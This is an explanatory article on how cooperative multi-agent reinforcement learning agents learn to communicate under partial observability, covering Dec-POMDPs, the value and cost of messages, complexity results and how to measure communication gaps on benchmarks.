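# How Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Communicate under Partial Observability

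## Cooperative agents that each see part of the world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, the agents form a team and all receive the same reward, so no agent gains from another's loss. Typical teams include robots searching an area together and cars crossing a junction without colliding. Each agent usually sees only its own surroundings. When one sees something that should change what another does, it needs a way to pass that information on. Research on learned communication studies how agents can learn to do this when no programmer has decided what their messages mean.

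In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes something, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, but nobody shows the agent what the right action would have been. The goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task, often with later rewards counted for less. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network whose parameters start at random values.

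A very small task illustrates most of the definitions. A target is in one of four sectors, all equally likely. A scout sees which sector holds the target. A driver cannot see the target and must choose a sector to drive to. The team earns a reward of 1 if the driver chooses correctly and 0 otherwise.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: several agents with private observations act on one hidden state for one shared reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

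- A finite set of agents. In the example these are the scout and the driver.
- A set of states *S*, with a probability distribution *b*₀ over the starting state. The state is everything about the world that bears on what happens next. Here it is the target's sector, and *b*₀ gives each sector probability 1/4.
- A set of actions *A*ᵢ for each agent *i*. One action from every agent makes a joint action **a**. The driver has four actions, and the scout, for the moment, has none that matter.
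- A transition function, Pr(*s*′ | *s*, **a**), the probability that joint action **a** in state *s* leads to state *s*′. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than *s* affects this probability. The target stays where it is.
- A reward function *R*(*s*, **a**), which yields one number for the whole team.
- A set of observations for each agent, and an observation function, Pr(**o** | **a**, *s*′), the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to *s*′. The scout's observation is the sector. The driver's is always blank.
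- A horizon, which is the number of steps before the task ends, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward by γ for every step of delay.

One observation seldom reveals the state, so agents need memory. An agent's history *h*ᵢ is everything it has observed, done and been told so far. A local policy πᵢ maps that history to an action, or to a probability for each action, and a joint policy π is one local policy per agent. The team's problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return:

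V(π) = E[ *R*(*s*₀, **a**₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, **a**₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, **a**₂) + … ]

This differs from ordinary single-agent learning because π is restricted. The probability of a joint action must factor into a product, π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(*a*₁ | *h*₁) × … × πₙ(*a*ₙ | *h*ₙ), so no agent's choice can depend on what only another agent knows. The driver, for example, can follow any policy that doesn't depend on the target.

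This restriction makes the problem much harder to solve. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that it is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a finite horizon. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, compared with single exponential time for one agent with partial observations. Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The environment picks two positions on a grid and shows one to each agent, which must name a tile for it. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles obey the puzzle's rules. Since neither agent knows which position the other has seen, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. The task would be far easier if they could compare positions. There are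 also too many joint policies to search exhaustively. For four agents with four actions, five observations and ten steps, Amato's count is a number with about 23.5 million digits. Learning algorithms look for good policies and rarely guarantee the best one.

### Actions that inform, and messages

The Dec-POMDP as defined has no communication channel, but its agents can still inform one another. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe two robots that must meet. The robots have agreed to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and at another place otherwise. Robot 2's position is part of the task and also determines where they meet. This is implicit communication, in which an agent informs a partner through an action that is also part of the task, or through that action's visible effects.

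Explicit communication uses a channel that affects only what the receivers know. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) have each agent choose both an environment action, which changes the world, and a communication action, or message, which reaches the other agents but has no direct effect on the state or the reward, at every step. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication*, formalize this by adding a set of messages *M* to a Dec-POMDP and letting each policy depend on both observations and received messages.

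Goldman and Zilberstein also let a message carry a penalty for using the channel, for instance for bandwidth or for the risk that a competitor overhears it. The penalty does not change the definition. A channel does not create a new kind of problem either. Amato points out that the ordinary model can include messages as additional actions and observations, with their penalty subtracted from the reward. Researchers still describe messages separately because that is easier to work with and may scale better.

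A protocol is the senders' rule for choosing messages together with the receivers' rule for responding to them. Some authors use the word for the senders' rule alone, which hides the main difficulty of learning a protocol. The rate is the number of bits an agent may send per decision; a rate of *b* bits allows 2ᵇ different messages.

### What a message is worth to the driver

If the channel is closed, the driver's choice cannot depend on the target's sector, so the driver is right with probability 1/4 whether it always picks the same sector or picks at random.

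Now suppose the scout can send one bit before the driver chooses. The driver can receive only two different messages, so if it has a fixed response to each, it visits at most two sectors and succeeds for at most two of the four equally likely targets. The best success rate is therefore 1/2. Randomising does not help, because a random rule's success rate is an average of the rates of fixed rules. Different codes reach this limit. The scout might send 0 for sectors 1 and 2 and 1 for sectors 3 and 4, with the driver going to sector 1 after a 0 and sector 3 after a 1. Or it might send 0 for sector 1 and 1 for the other three, with the driver going to sector 1 after a 0 and sector 2 after a 1. The second code always succeeds when the target is in sector 1 and succeeds a third of the time otherwise, which also averages to 1/2.

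With two bits there are four messages, one for each sector, and the driver can succeed every time. A third bit adds nothing.

The general bound takes one line. Let σ(*m* | *s*) be the probability that the scout sends *m* when the target is in sector *s*, and δ(*s* | *m*) the probability that the driver goes to *s* after *m*. Then

success = ¼ Σₛ Σₘ σ(*m* | *s*) δ(*s* | *m*) ≤ ¼ Σₘ Σₛ δ(*s* | *m*) = (number of messages) / 4,

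because σ is never more than 1 and the driver's probabilities add up to 1 for each message. These figures are ceilings for the best possible protocol. They do not say that a pair of learners will find it.

### Training together, acting apart

Most teams of this kind learn under centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training can use data from all the agents, but each trained agent acts only on its own history and the messages it receives. In a simulator, the training program can see the target, the scout's message and the driver's choice, and can use them to adjust both networks. After training, the driver has only the message. This method suits any task that designers can simulate beforehand, and Foerster and colleagues name groups of robots as the obvious case, but it doesn't suit agents that must learn while deployed without a common trainer.

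Many of these teams also use parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one network. This speeds up training because there are far fewer parameters to learn. The copies can still behave differently because each has its own observations and memory, and designers often add each agent's index number to its inputs so that the agent can specialise.

A protocol is emergent if the agents learned it from task reward, starting with random parameters and no meaning assigned to messages in advance. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) likewise describes symbols that begin with neither a meaning nor rules of use. An emergent protocol need not be readable by a person or resemble a language, because the reward depends only on whether the driver reaches the right sector.

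### Why a protocol is hard to learn

With two-bit messages, the scout has 4⁴ = 256 fixed rules for turning sectors into messages, and the driver has 256 for turning messages into sectors, which makes 65,536 pairs of rules. Exactly 24 of these pairs always succeed, because there are 24 ways to give the four sectors different messages and only one driver rule correctly decodes each. A programmer can easily write down any of the 24 pairs, but two learners have to arrive at rules that match.

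If the driver ignores the message, every rule the scout could adopt earns 1/4, so the reward does not favor an informative rule over a useless one. If the scout's messages are unrelated to the target, every rule the driver could adopt also earns 1/4, so the reward does not favor listening. When both conditions hold, neither agent can improve the result by changing its rule alone.

Worse, the reward can discourage a useful message. Suppose the scout sees the target in sector 3 and sends a message that could serve as the name for that sector. The driver has not yet learned what the message means and goes to sector 1. The team earns 0, and the scout, in the words of Foerster and colleagues, "will be discouraged from sending that message again". A message earns reward only if the receiver already responds to it correctly, but the receiver can learn the correct response only if the sender uses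 the message consistently.

Random parameters rarely leave a sender's messages wholly unrelated to what it sees, so the driver can usually start learning from a slight accidental link between one sector and one message. But the team can still stall. Suppose the scout uses the same message for sectors 3 and 4, and the driver responds to it by going to sector 3. The scout never sends the spare message, which would take the driver to sector 1. The team now succeeds three times in four, and again neither agent can do better by changing alone.

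Larger tasks make all of this harder. The sender's rule maps whole histories to sequences of messages, so the number of possible protocols grows very quickly. Each agent also learns while its partners are changing, so a response that once worked may stop working. The eventual reward depends on many messages and actions, with little to indicate which of them contributed to it. The first deep-learning papers on the subject described these problems, and *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) still reports that agents often need a great deal of experience to establish a meaningful protocol because the learning signal is sparse and noisy.

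### From hand-written protocols to learned ones

For a long time designers avoided the problem by writing the protocol themselves. Goldman and Zilberstein say that earlier research on distributed artificial intelligence assumed a known and fixed language, and they cite KQML, a standard format for messages between software agents. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives the example of robot soccer, where the players' programs broadcast their position and their distance from the ball at every step. Hand-written protocols at least made it easy to study whether communication was useful. In *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems*, Balch and Arkin (1994) ran thousands of simulations of robots on three tasks with three types of communication. Communication improved performance considerably on some tasks and apparently not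 at all on others. Where it helped, the simplest type did almost as well as the more complex ones.

By then, other researchers had begun to let signals form by themselves, at first through simulated evolution. A 1992 experiment by Werner and Dyer, whose abstract appears in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, closely resembles the scout and the driver. Females could see males and emit sounds, while males were blind but could hear. The population started with random neural networks and evolved simple protocols for finding mates. According to the abstract of a later study by MacLennan and Burghardt in the same bibliography, fitness rose about 26 times faster when simulated organisms could communicate than when the experimenters suppressed communication. With learning added, it rose about 100 times faster.

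Kasai and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose the content of their messages in a predator–prey game. They used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of future reward for every combination of situation and action. Giles and Jim evolved protocols for a similar game. Tabular methods worked only on small tasks, because a table needs an entry for every situation and the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The evolutionary work was limited in a different way, because it relied on a fitness function carefully designed to speed up learning, as Foerster and colleagues note.

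Deep networks removed the need for a table because they can generalise from familiar situations to similar ones. In early 2016, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) presented the first deep reinforcement learners to develop a protocol. In one of the riddles, prisoners stand in a line, each wearing a red or a blue hat. Each prisoner sees the hats in front, hears the answers from behind, and must name the colour of his own hat. The best plan is for the rearmost prisoner to say "blue" if he sees an even number of blue hats and "red" if he sees an odd number, which lets everyone else work out their own colour. The trained agents' answers agreed fully with this plan for three and five prisoners, but only about half the time for twelve or more. With ten prisoners, the team scored close to the best plan and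 well above tabular Q-learning. By the definitions above, this was implicit communication, since each answer counted towards the team's reward as a guess and also informed the prisoners in front.

Explicit communication channels followed within months with RIAL, DIAL and CommNet, three ways of training agents to send messages. By the end of 2023, Zhu and colleagues could classify 41 such models. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) compared 29 publications on explicit and implicit methods and found that the best design depends heavily on the task.

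## When a task needs communication

A channel is worth building only if the team can do better with it than without it. The value of communication is the expected return of the best team with the channel minus that of the best team without it, called the silence baseline. In the scout's task, the silence baseline is 1/4. A two-bit channel raises the expected return to 1, so its value is 3/4, while a one-bit channel has a value of 1/4. If sending messages carries a penalty, it is subtracted from the team's return. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, therefore define the value of communication as the expected improvement in performance minus the penalty for the messages.

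The full-sharing baseline is the performance of the best possible team when every agent receives all agents' observations, and it sets an upper limit. If sending messages carries no penalty, the best team with a channel performs between the two baselines. It does at least as well as the lower baseline because its agents can ignore the messages, and no better than the upper one because messages can't reveal more than the agents have jointly observed. If the baselines are equal, no channel can help, whatever the protocol or training.

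Full sharing in effect turns the team into one planner that chooses everyone's actions from everyone's observations. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) built a model with this planner at one extreme and the silent team at the other. Between them are teams whose messages arrive late or carry a penalty. The model also covers teams whose actions affect whether they can communicate later, as when an aircraft flies into an area where an opponent is jamming radio signals. The value of a channel then depends partly on where the agents go. It also depends on when messages arrive. A message that reaches the driver after the choice of sector would help only if the driver could turn round.

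In the silence baseline, the agents don't use the channel, but anything they gain from implicit communication still counts towards the baseline. If the scout had its own car and the driver could watch it set off towards the target, a channel might add nothing.

### Changing what the driver knows

Designers can rarely compute both baselines exactly, so they need a condition they can check by looking at the task. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) calls partial observability meaningful if one agent observes something that is relevant to another agent's current or future choice, and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer from its own observations. The original task meets every part of this condition, and small changes to the task can break one part at a time.

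| Variant | Silence baseline | Full-sharing baseline | Value of a free two-bit channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| The driver sees the target too | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The driver can infer the sector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The driver can narrow it to two sectors | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nobody sees the target | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The target is in the same sector on every run | 1 | 1 | 0 |

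The driver can infer the sector only if something it observes is correlated with the target. Suppose the wind always blows from the target's sector and the driver can feel it. The target is still hidden, so the task is still formally partially observable, but the scout has nothing to add. If the wind reveals only whether the target is in sectors 1 and 2 or in sectors 3 and 4, one bit from the scout is enough. The scout sends 0 for sectors 1 and 3 and 1 for sectors 2 and 4, and the driver combines the bit with the wind direction to identify the sector.

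When no agent sees the target, the driver needs information that no teammate has. A designer who notices only that the driver performs poorly might add a communication channel, but the team needs a better sensor. A channel also doesn't help when a scout sees the target's colour but not its sector, because the colour doesn't affect where the driver should go.

*When to Communicate* (2026) traces the value of communication to differences between the agents' beliefs, meaning the probabilities each agent assigns to the possible states given its own history. Such differences are necessary in these examples but not sufficient. The scout that sees only the colour has different beliefs from the driver, but telling the driver about them changes nothing.

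Meaningful partial observability also does not determine how much a channel can help. If the target were in sector 1 on 97 runs out of 100, the condition would still hold, but the driver could succeed on those 97 runs by always going to sector 1. Messages could then raise its success rate by at most 0.03.

### Tasks that a fixed plan can solve

As the target that never moves illustrates, a communication channel has no value when a task always starts in the same state and each joint action has only one possible result. The expected return then depends only on the sequence of joint actions. A policy that reacts to noisy observations may produce different sequences on different runs, but its expected return is an average of those sequences' returns, which cannot exceed the return of the best single sequence. Each agent can therefore memorise its part of the best sequence and take each action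 at the right time step without observing anything. Even a planner with everyone's observations could do no better, so the two baselines are equal.

A policy of this kind, called open-loop, needs only the time step and the identity of the agent it controls. Ellis and colleagues trained such policies on StarCraft battles widely used to test cooperative learners, and the policies won many of the battles. A task that such a policy can solve may still be hard, because finding a good sequence of actions can take a lot of training, but messages between trained agents could not reduce that difficulty.

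Randomness is therefore necessary for communication to have value, but it is not enough. If the target's sector were random on every run but visible to every agent, no agent would need to be told it. One agent must observe a random event that another agent does not, and the event must affect what the second agent should do.

### What free messages change

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) gives the most systematic results on this question. Its model, the COM-MTDP, is a Dec-POMDP with messages. At each step, every agent observes, sends a message, receives the others' messages and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and all agents know the model and forget nothing.

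They proved that when messages are free, a team can do no better than to have every agent send its whole observation at every step. The proof shows that this full-sharing team can imitate any other team, whatever code that team uses. Each agent in the full-sharing team knows what every agent has observed, so it can work out which messages the other team would have sent, reconstruct the history it would have had in that team, and take the same action. The full-sharing team can therefore earn at least as much. For instance, a driver who receives "sector 3" can work out what a coarser code would have reported and act on that, but could not recover the sector from the coarser code alone.

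The theorem assumes a channel wide enough to carry whole observations. It also concerns the best policy that exists, which a learner may not find. A network that receives everything its teammates see has more inputs to process and may not learn to use them well.

Free sharing also makes the best policy easier to compute. Pynadath and Tambe sorted team tasks by complexity class, that is, by how the work needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem's description. The question in each case is whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount within a given number of steps. The classes, from smallest to largest, are these:

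- **P**: an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP**: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- **PSPACE**: an algorithm can answer the question with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- **NEXP**: even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, partly because the solution itself can be exponentially long.

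A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that NEXP-complete problems provably have no such algorithms, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time.

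The results depend on what the agents observe and what messages cost:

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees the state | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even pooled observations may leave doubt | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
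| No agent observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The general case is NEXP-complete. It is at least this hard because any Dec-POMDP is a COM-MTDP with an empty set of messages, and Bernstein and colleagues had already shown that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete. To show that messages make the problem no harder, Pynadath and Tambe describe a procedure that guesses and writes down a joint policy, then calculates its return by working backwards over every combination of histories. These steps take exponential time if the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

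When messages are free, the imitation argument leaves only one message rule to consider. Under that rule all agents have the same information, so the team can be treated as a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action. Planning for a single agent with partial observations is PSPACE-complete. Any single-agent problem is also a team problem with one member, so the team's problem is exactly as hard. If the pooled observations also reveal the state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, for which planning is P-complete.

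Messages make no difference in the first and last rows. When every agent sees the state, each can compute the best joint action and carry out its own part. When no agent observes anything, each agent's history is just a count of the steps so far, and a message could only repeat what the receiver already knows. The team's best policy is then a fixed sequence of actions, as in a deterministic task.

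A team can perform worse even when its planning problem falls in a lower complexity class. Switching off every sensor reduces the problem from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, but Pynadath and Tambe would expect the team to earn less reward. P-complete problems can also be impractical to solve, because the time required is polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. The table is still useful to designers. When communication is nearly free, broadcasting everything can greatly simplify planning. Extra sensors also help if they let the pooled observations reveal the state.

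### Why informed agents still need conventions

Agents who see everything can still have a coordination problem, although the first row of the table may seem to imply otherwise. Suppose the scout also has a car, both agents see the target, and the team receives a reward of 1 only if exactly one of them drives to it. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to go, they succeed half the time. If both run the same deterministic network on the same inputs, they always fail, because either both go or both stay. The rules "the scout goes" and "the driver goes" would each solve the problem completely, but nothing either agent can see favours one over the other.

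Under Pynadath and Tambe's theorems, this task is solvable without messages because the theorems concern whether a good joint policy exists. Someone still has to choose such a policy and give each agent its part. Goldman and Zilberstein make the same assumption explicitly. Their agents can share everything while they plan, and face limits on communication only once they start acting. For example, two robots might agree in advance to meet at one place if the sun is shining and at another if it isn't. They can then coordinate without messages because both can see the weather and remember the agreement.

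Centralised training can supply this kind of agreement too, since the agents adapt to one another before deployment. Agents without a shared plan or shared training might benefit from a message such as "I am going", even when neither knows anything the other doesn't. But they would need to have agreed beforehand on what the message means and who should give way.

### When messages cost something

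Most real channels use up bandwidth, energy or time, so the useful question is often when to send. In the scout's task, suppose the target is in sector 1 with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three with probability 0.05. Each message costs *c*, and staying silent costs nothing. Three simple protocols then have these expected returns:

- **Never send.** The driver goes to sector 1 and the team earns 0.85.
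- **Always send the sector.** The driver always succeeds and the team earns 1 − *c*. This beats never sending if *c* is below 0.15.
- **Send only when the target is in sector 2, 3 or 4.** The driver goes to sector 1 unless a message arrives. It always succeeds, and the scout sends a message on 15% of runs, so the team earns 1 − 0.15*c*. This beats never sending if *c* is below 1.

With a penalty of 0.5 per message, always sending earns 0.5, which is much worse than having no channel, while sending only in the rare cases when the target is outside sector 1 earns 0.925. Selective sending earns more because the driver can infer from silence that the target is in sector 1. Each message the scout sends turns a certain failure into a success, so it is worth sending at any penalty below 1.

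This saving depends on the driver knowing the scout's rule and on the channel being reliable. If the channel loses a fraction *q* of the messages, the driver mistakes each lost message for "sector 1", and a message is worth sending only if *c* is below 1 − *q*.

Becker and colleagues observe that "not communicating is in itself a form of communication". In their example, Alice goes to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. Bob can carry on cooking without ringing Alice, because she would have rung him if anything had gone wrong, such as the car breaking down or the shop running out. If he considered only what he might learn from a call now, he would conclude that he should keep ringing her to check.

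The myopic approach, a standard shortcut for deciding when to communicate, can lead an agent to communicate when it should wait. It treats the present step as the only chance to communicate and the agent making the calculation as the only one that could start. In an example with two rovers, rover 1 is equally likely to collect a sample of type A or type B, and rover 2 plans to collect an A. The team earns 12 if the samples match and 2 if they don't. If rover 1 finds a B, a message makes rover 2 change its plan, which is worth 10 minus the communication cost *C*, so rover 1 should send one if *C* is below 10. Rover 2 doesn't know what rover 1 has found. Since a mismatch has probability 1/2, asking appears to be worth 5 − *C* under the shortcut. But if rover 2 always asks, the team loses *C* on every run, whereas if it waits for rover 1 to report a B, the team loses *C* only half the time and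 acts just as well.

Pynadath and Tambe studied the timing of one costly message in more detail. In their scenario, an escort helicopter and a transport helicopter fly across enemy territory, and the escort can destroy a radar station on the way. The transport has to fly low and slowly until it knows the radar is gone, either by seeing this for itself or by receiving the escort's message. The team's reward is higher the earlier the helicopters arrive. Another of their theorems shows that the escort should report the radar's destruction immediately if the expected loss from leaving teammates uninformed is at least the expected cost of the message. Calculating this exactly requires considering every possible future, which takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon.

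They compared simpler rules with this one while varying the penalty for sending a message and how easily the transport could see the radar's destruction. Always reporting lost 0.161 on average and did worst when the penalty was high and the transport could easily see the destruction. Never reporting lost almost the same, 0.160, but did worst when the penalty was low and the transport could not see it. A rule called STEAM, which compares a single estimate of the loss from poor coordination with the penalty for a message, lost an average of 0.063 or 0.083, depending on its setting.

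In the best policy overall, the escort waited one step when the transport had a good chance of seeing the destruction, then sent a message only if the transport was still flying slowly. The escort could not see the transport's mode of flight directly, but it could infer it from the change in position and so tell whether a message was necessary. The search for the best policy found this inference without anyone programming it. The inference added only 0.011 to the average return and at most 0.120.

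### What a costly message should contain

Goldman and Zilberstein studied what agents should send as well as when. They assumed that pooled observations reveal the state, that every message carries the same penalty, and that whenever one agent starts an exchange, the others send their messages too. Under these conditions, no language does better than sending raw observations. The pooled observations already determine the state, so sending more would not help, and shorter messages would not reduce the penalty. Each agent needs to send only its latest observation, because earlier ones add nothing once the current state is known.

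The result no longer holds when some messages are penalized more than others. Two robots trying to meet might then do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or just their distance from a landmark, if that message carries a smaller penalty. Most learned channels have a limited rate, which also favors shorter messages. The theorem is therefore a reason to include raw observations among the first messages a designer tries, but not to expect a good learned protocol to resemble them.

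Deciding when to send a message can be hard even when agents know what to send. Goldman and Zilberstein found that letting agents send messages, with a penalty for each one, leaves planning as hard as before in the worst case, because the penalty may be so high that the team has to plan without communicating. Their meeting robots belong to an easier class, in which neither robot's movements affect the other's movements or observations, and the robots' combined observations reveal the state. Planning for that class is NP-complete with or without messages.

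Approximate rules can still do well. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) simulates two robots that head for an agreed meeting place and exchange information when a myopic calculation favours it. The robots wait longer to communicate when the message cost is higher and they are farther apart, until the information would improve their choice of meeting place more. Across 1,000 simulated runs, robots using this rule could outperform robots that communicated sub-goals, which did better than robots that never communicated.

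### Which tasks allow efficient solutions

If costly communication is intractable in general, designers need to know which tasks are tractable. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, try to identify these tasks by their information structure, which specifies who knows what and when. They treat each agent at each step as a separate decision-maker. The structure is quasi-classical if every decision-maker knows everything known to the earlier decision-makers who influence it. In the strict version, it also knows their actions. Liu et al. classify a task by the information that agents share automatically, before any optional messages.

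The scout's task is quasi-classical because, before any message, the scout does nothing that affects the driver. The task becomes non-classical if the scout can push the target into another sector and the driver gets a blurred view of the result. The push then affects what the driver sees, and the scout chose it using an observation that the driver doesn't have. To interpret the blurred view, the driver has to take account of the scout's rule for pushing. If the rule changes, so does the best interpretation, so a planner has to work out both together.

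Optional messages may not remove the difficulty. When messages are heavily penalized, the team can send only a few, and the information structure may stay non-classical. Liu and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal strategy is then PSPACE-hard, even if the pooled observations are informative about the state.

Quasi-classical tasks can be hard too. If an agent may use private information to decide whether to share, finding the best strategy is NP-hard. Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting the decision to share depend only on what all the agents already know, though the content shared can still be private. In their standard example, where an agent picks which items of its history to share, this restriction rules out informative silence. The scout must decide whether to send without using the target's sector, so it either always sends or never sends.

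In the scout's task, when each message reduces the reward by 0.15, always sending and never sending both earn 0.85, while sending only in the three rare cases earns 0.9775. The restriction makes planning easier, but here it gives up the entire 0.1275 that communication could have added.

Liu and colleagues impose two further conditions. The agents must not share or remember actions that have no effect on the state, and for any one agent, the observations of all the others must carry at least some information about every difference in the state. The scout and the driver fail the second condition because the driver's view is blank, even though their task has only four sectors and is easy to solve by hand. Meeting the conditions guarantees efficiency, but many easy tasks don't meet them.

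Liu and colleagues give algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time under these conditions when agents automatically share suitable information, such as all observations one step late. Quasi-polynomial time is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. One algorithm plans with a known model, and another learns from experience. Some of the sharing arrangements require extra assumptions about the task, and each single-step team decision must be easy to solve.

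The approach was tested on two small benchmarks, with one-step-late sharing as the baseline and a penalty for each additional item shared. In Dectiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before deciding which to open. Over ten steps, the team earned a reward of 3.31 with no additional sharing. With additional sharing, its reward after penalties rose as the penalty fell, from 3.37 at 0.1 per item to 3.51 at 0.05 and 3.69 at 0.01. With full sharing and no penalty, it earned 3.87.

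The results on Grid3x3, where two robots try to meet on a three-by-three grid, were less orderly. Over ten steps the team earned 0.73 with no additional sharing and 1.03 when each shared item carried a penalty of 0.01, but only 0.15 with full sharing and no penalty. By Pynadath and Tambe's imitation argument, the best fully informed team cannot do worse than a team with less information. The 0.15 must therefore reflect a failure to find a good policy, so it is not a valid full-sharing baseline.

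## Measuring the need for communication in a task or benchmark

On most benchmarks, designers have to estimate the silence and full-sharing baselines by training teams, and a trained team may fall well short of the best possible one, as the fully informed robots did on Grid3x3. A careful test has four steps:

1. Build the strongest silent team available. Train it with several algorithms, give its agents memory, and write its rules by hand if good rules are easy to see.
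2. Train a full-sharing team with the same algorithms and at least as much training.
3. Repeat both with many seeds and compare the scores. A seed fixes the random numbers used in one training run, and results can differ greatly from seed to seed.
4. If the gap is small, look for side channels, meaning other inputs that already carry what the messages would carry.

*HiComm* (2026) uses this comparison on a cyber-defence task, StarCraft battles and simulated football. It measures how much a new communication method closes the gap between a team without communication and a team with full observations. *CoCoBench* (2026) reports all three scores, but for task planners rather than reinforcement learners. The planners succeeded on 36.7% of tasks without messages, 39.6% with messages, and 48.0% when one central planner received every agent's observations. Messages therefore closed about a quarter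 of the gap. The central planner also chose every agent's action, so part of the remaining gap may come from easier coordination.

It also helps to compare communicating and silent agents with nothing hidden, because any advantage that remains must come from something other than missing information. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) did this with agents based on language models. Communicating agents had a clear advantage over silent ones when each agent saw only part of the scene. When both agents saw every object, the two teams did about equally well in most conditions.

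### How training errors distort the gap

Let V₀ and V_F be the true silence and full-sharing baselines, and let e₀ and e_F be the amounts by which the trained teams fall short of them. Leaving aside chance differences between seeds,

measured gap = (V_F − e_F) − (V₀ − e₀) = (V_F − V₀) + e₀ − e_F.

A weak silent team makes communication look more valuable than it is, and a weak full-sharing team makes it look less valuable.

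*AgentComm-Bench* (2026) illustrates the first error. In its search task, a coordinator sends each agent a list of zones to visit. Without messages, the agents search at random and find 20.7% of the targets. A silent team could instead divide the zones before the search began, so part of the measured gap is due to the lack of a plan rather than a channel.

Teams trained without communication can also be weak baselines. In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) trained teams on the task with a tiger behind one of two doors. The best possible return without messages is 4.8 over four steps. Their own method averaged about 0, while the standard methods averaged about −15 because the agents opened the same door without listening first. Researchers who used those standard methods as the baseline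 would credit communication with almost 20 points that better play without messages could have earned.

Training silent agents to imitate a fully informed team is a shortcut that can fail, as *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains with an example. Two agents must cross by one of two passages, each with room for two small agents or one big one. The agents' sizes change between runs, and neither can see the other's size. A fully informed team sends both agents through the shorter passage when both are small. Silent agents that copy this jam the passage whenever the unseen partner is big. The best silent team always uses separate passages, which the fully informed team never demonstrates when both agents are small.

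The second error, using a weak full-sharing team, is also common. On six StarCraft maps, Li and colleagues compared AgentMixer, whose agents act on partial observations, with MAT, whose agents receive full information even after training. AgentMixer had the higher median win rate on five maps and tied on the sixth, so MAT's score is not a ceiling on performance. On one map, AgentMixer won 68% of its battles and MAT won 55%. Extra inputs can also hurt during training. When Phan and colleagues gave the network that combines the agents' value estimates every agent's raw history as well as the true state, that version did worst on all six of their noisy StarCraft maps.

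A full-sharing team can do at least as well as any silent team, so if the silent team scores higher, the designer should use its score for both baselines. The designer can also start the full-sharing network as a copy of the trained silent one, with the weights on the added inputs set to zero. The network then begins at the silent team's level, and further training shows whether the extra information helps.

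### Seeing the state is more than sharing observations

Many simulators make it easy to give agents the full state, and researchers often use a team that sees the full state as an upper bound on performance. But the state can include facts that no agent has observed, and no message could supply those.

The tiger task shows how large the difference can be. Listening costs each agent 1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85, independently for each agent. If both agents open the safe door, the team earns 20; if both open the tiger's door, it loses 50. Opening different doors, or opening the tiger's door alone, costs the team 100 or more. With two steps, the three kinds of team have these best expected returns:

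- **Silent:** −4. Acting on one's own noisy observation is too risky, so both agents listen twice.
- **Full-sharing:** about 10.8. Both agents listen once, which costs 2, and compare what they heard. With probability 0.7225 both heard correctly and with probability 0.0225 both heard wrongly. If they agree, they open the door that seems safe, which adds 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 = 13.325 on average. If they disagree, they listen again, which subtracts 0.255 × 2 = 0.51.
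- **Full-state:** 20. The agents see the tiger and open the other door at once.

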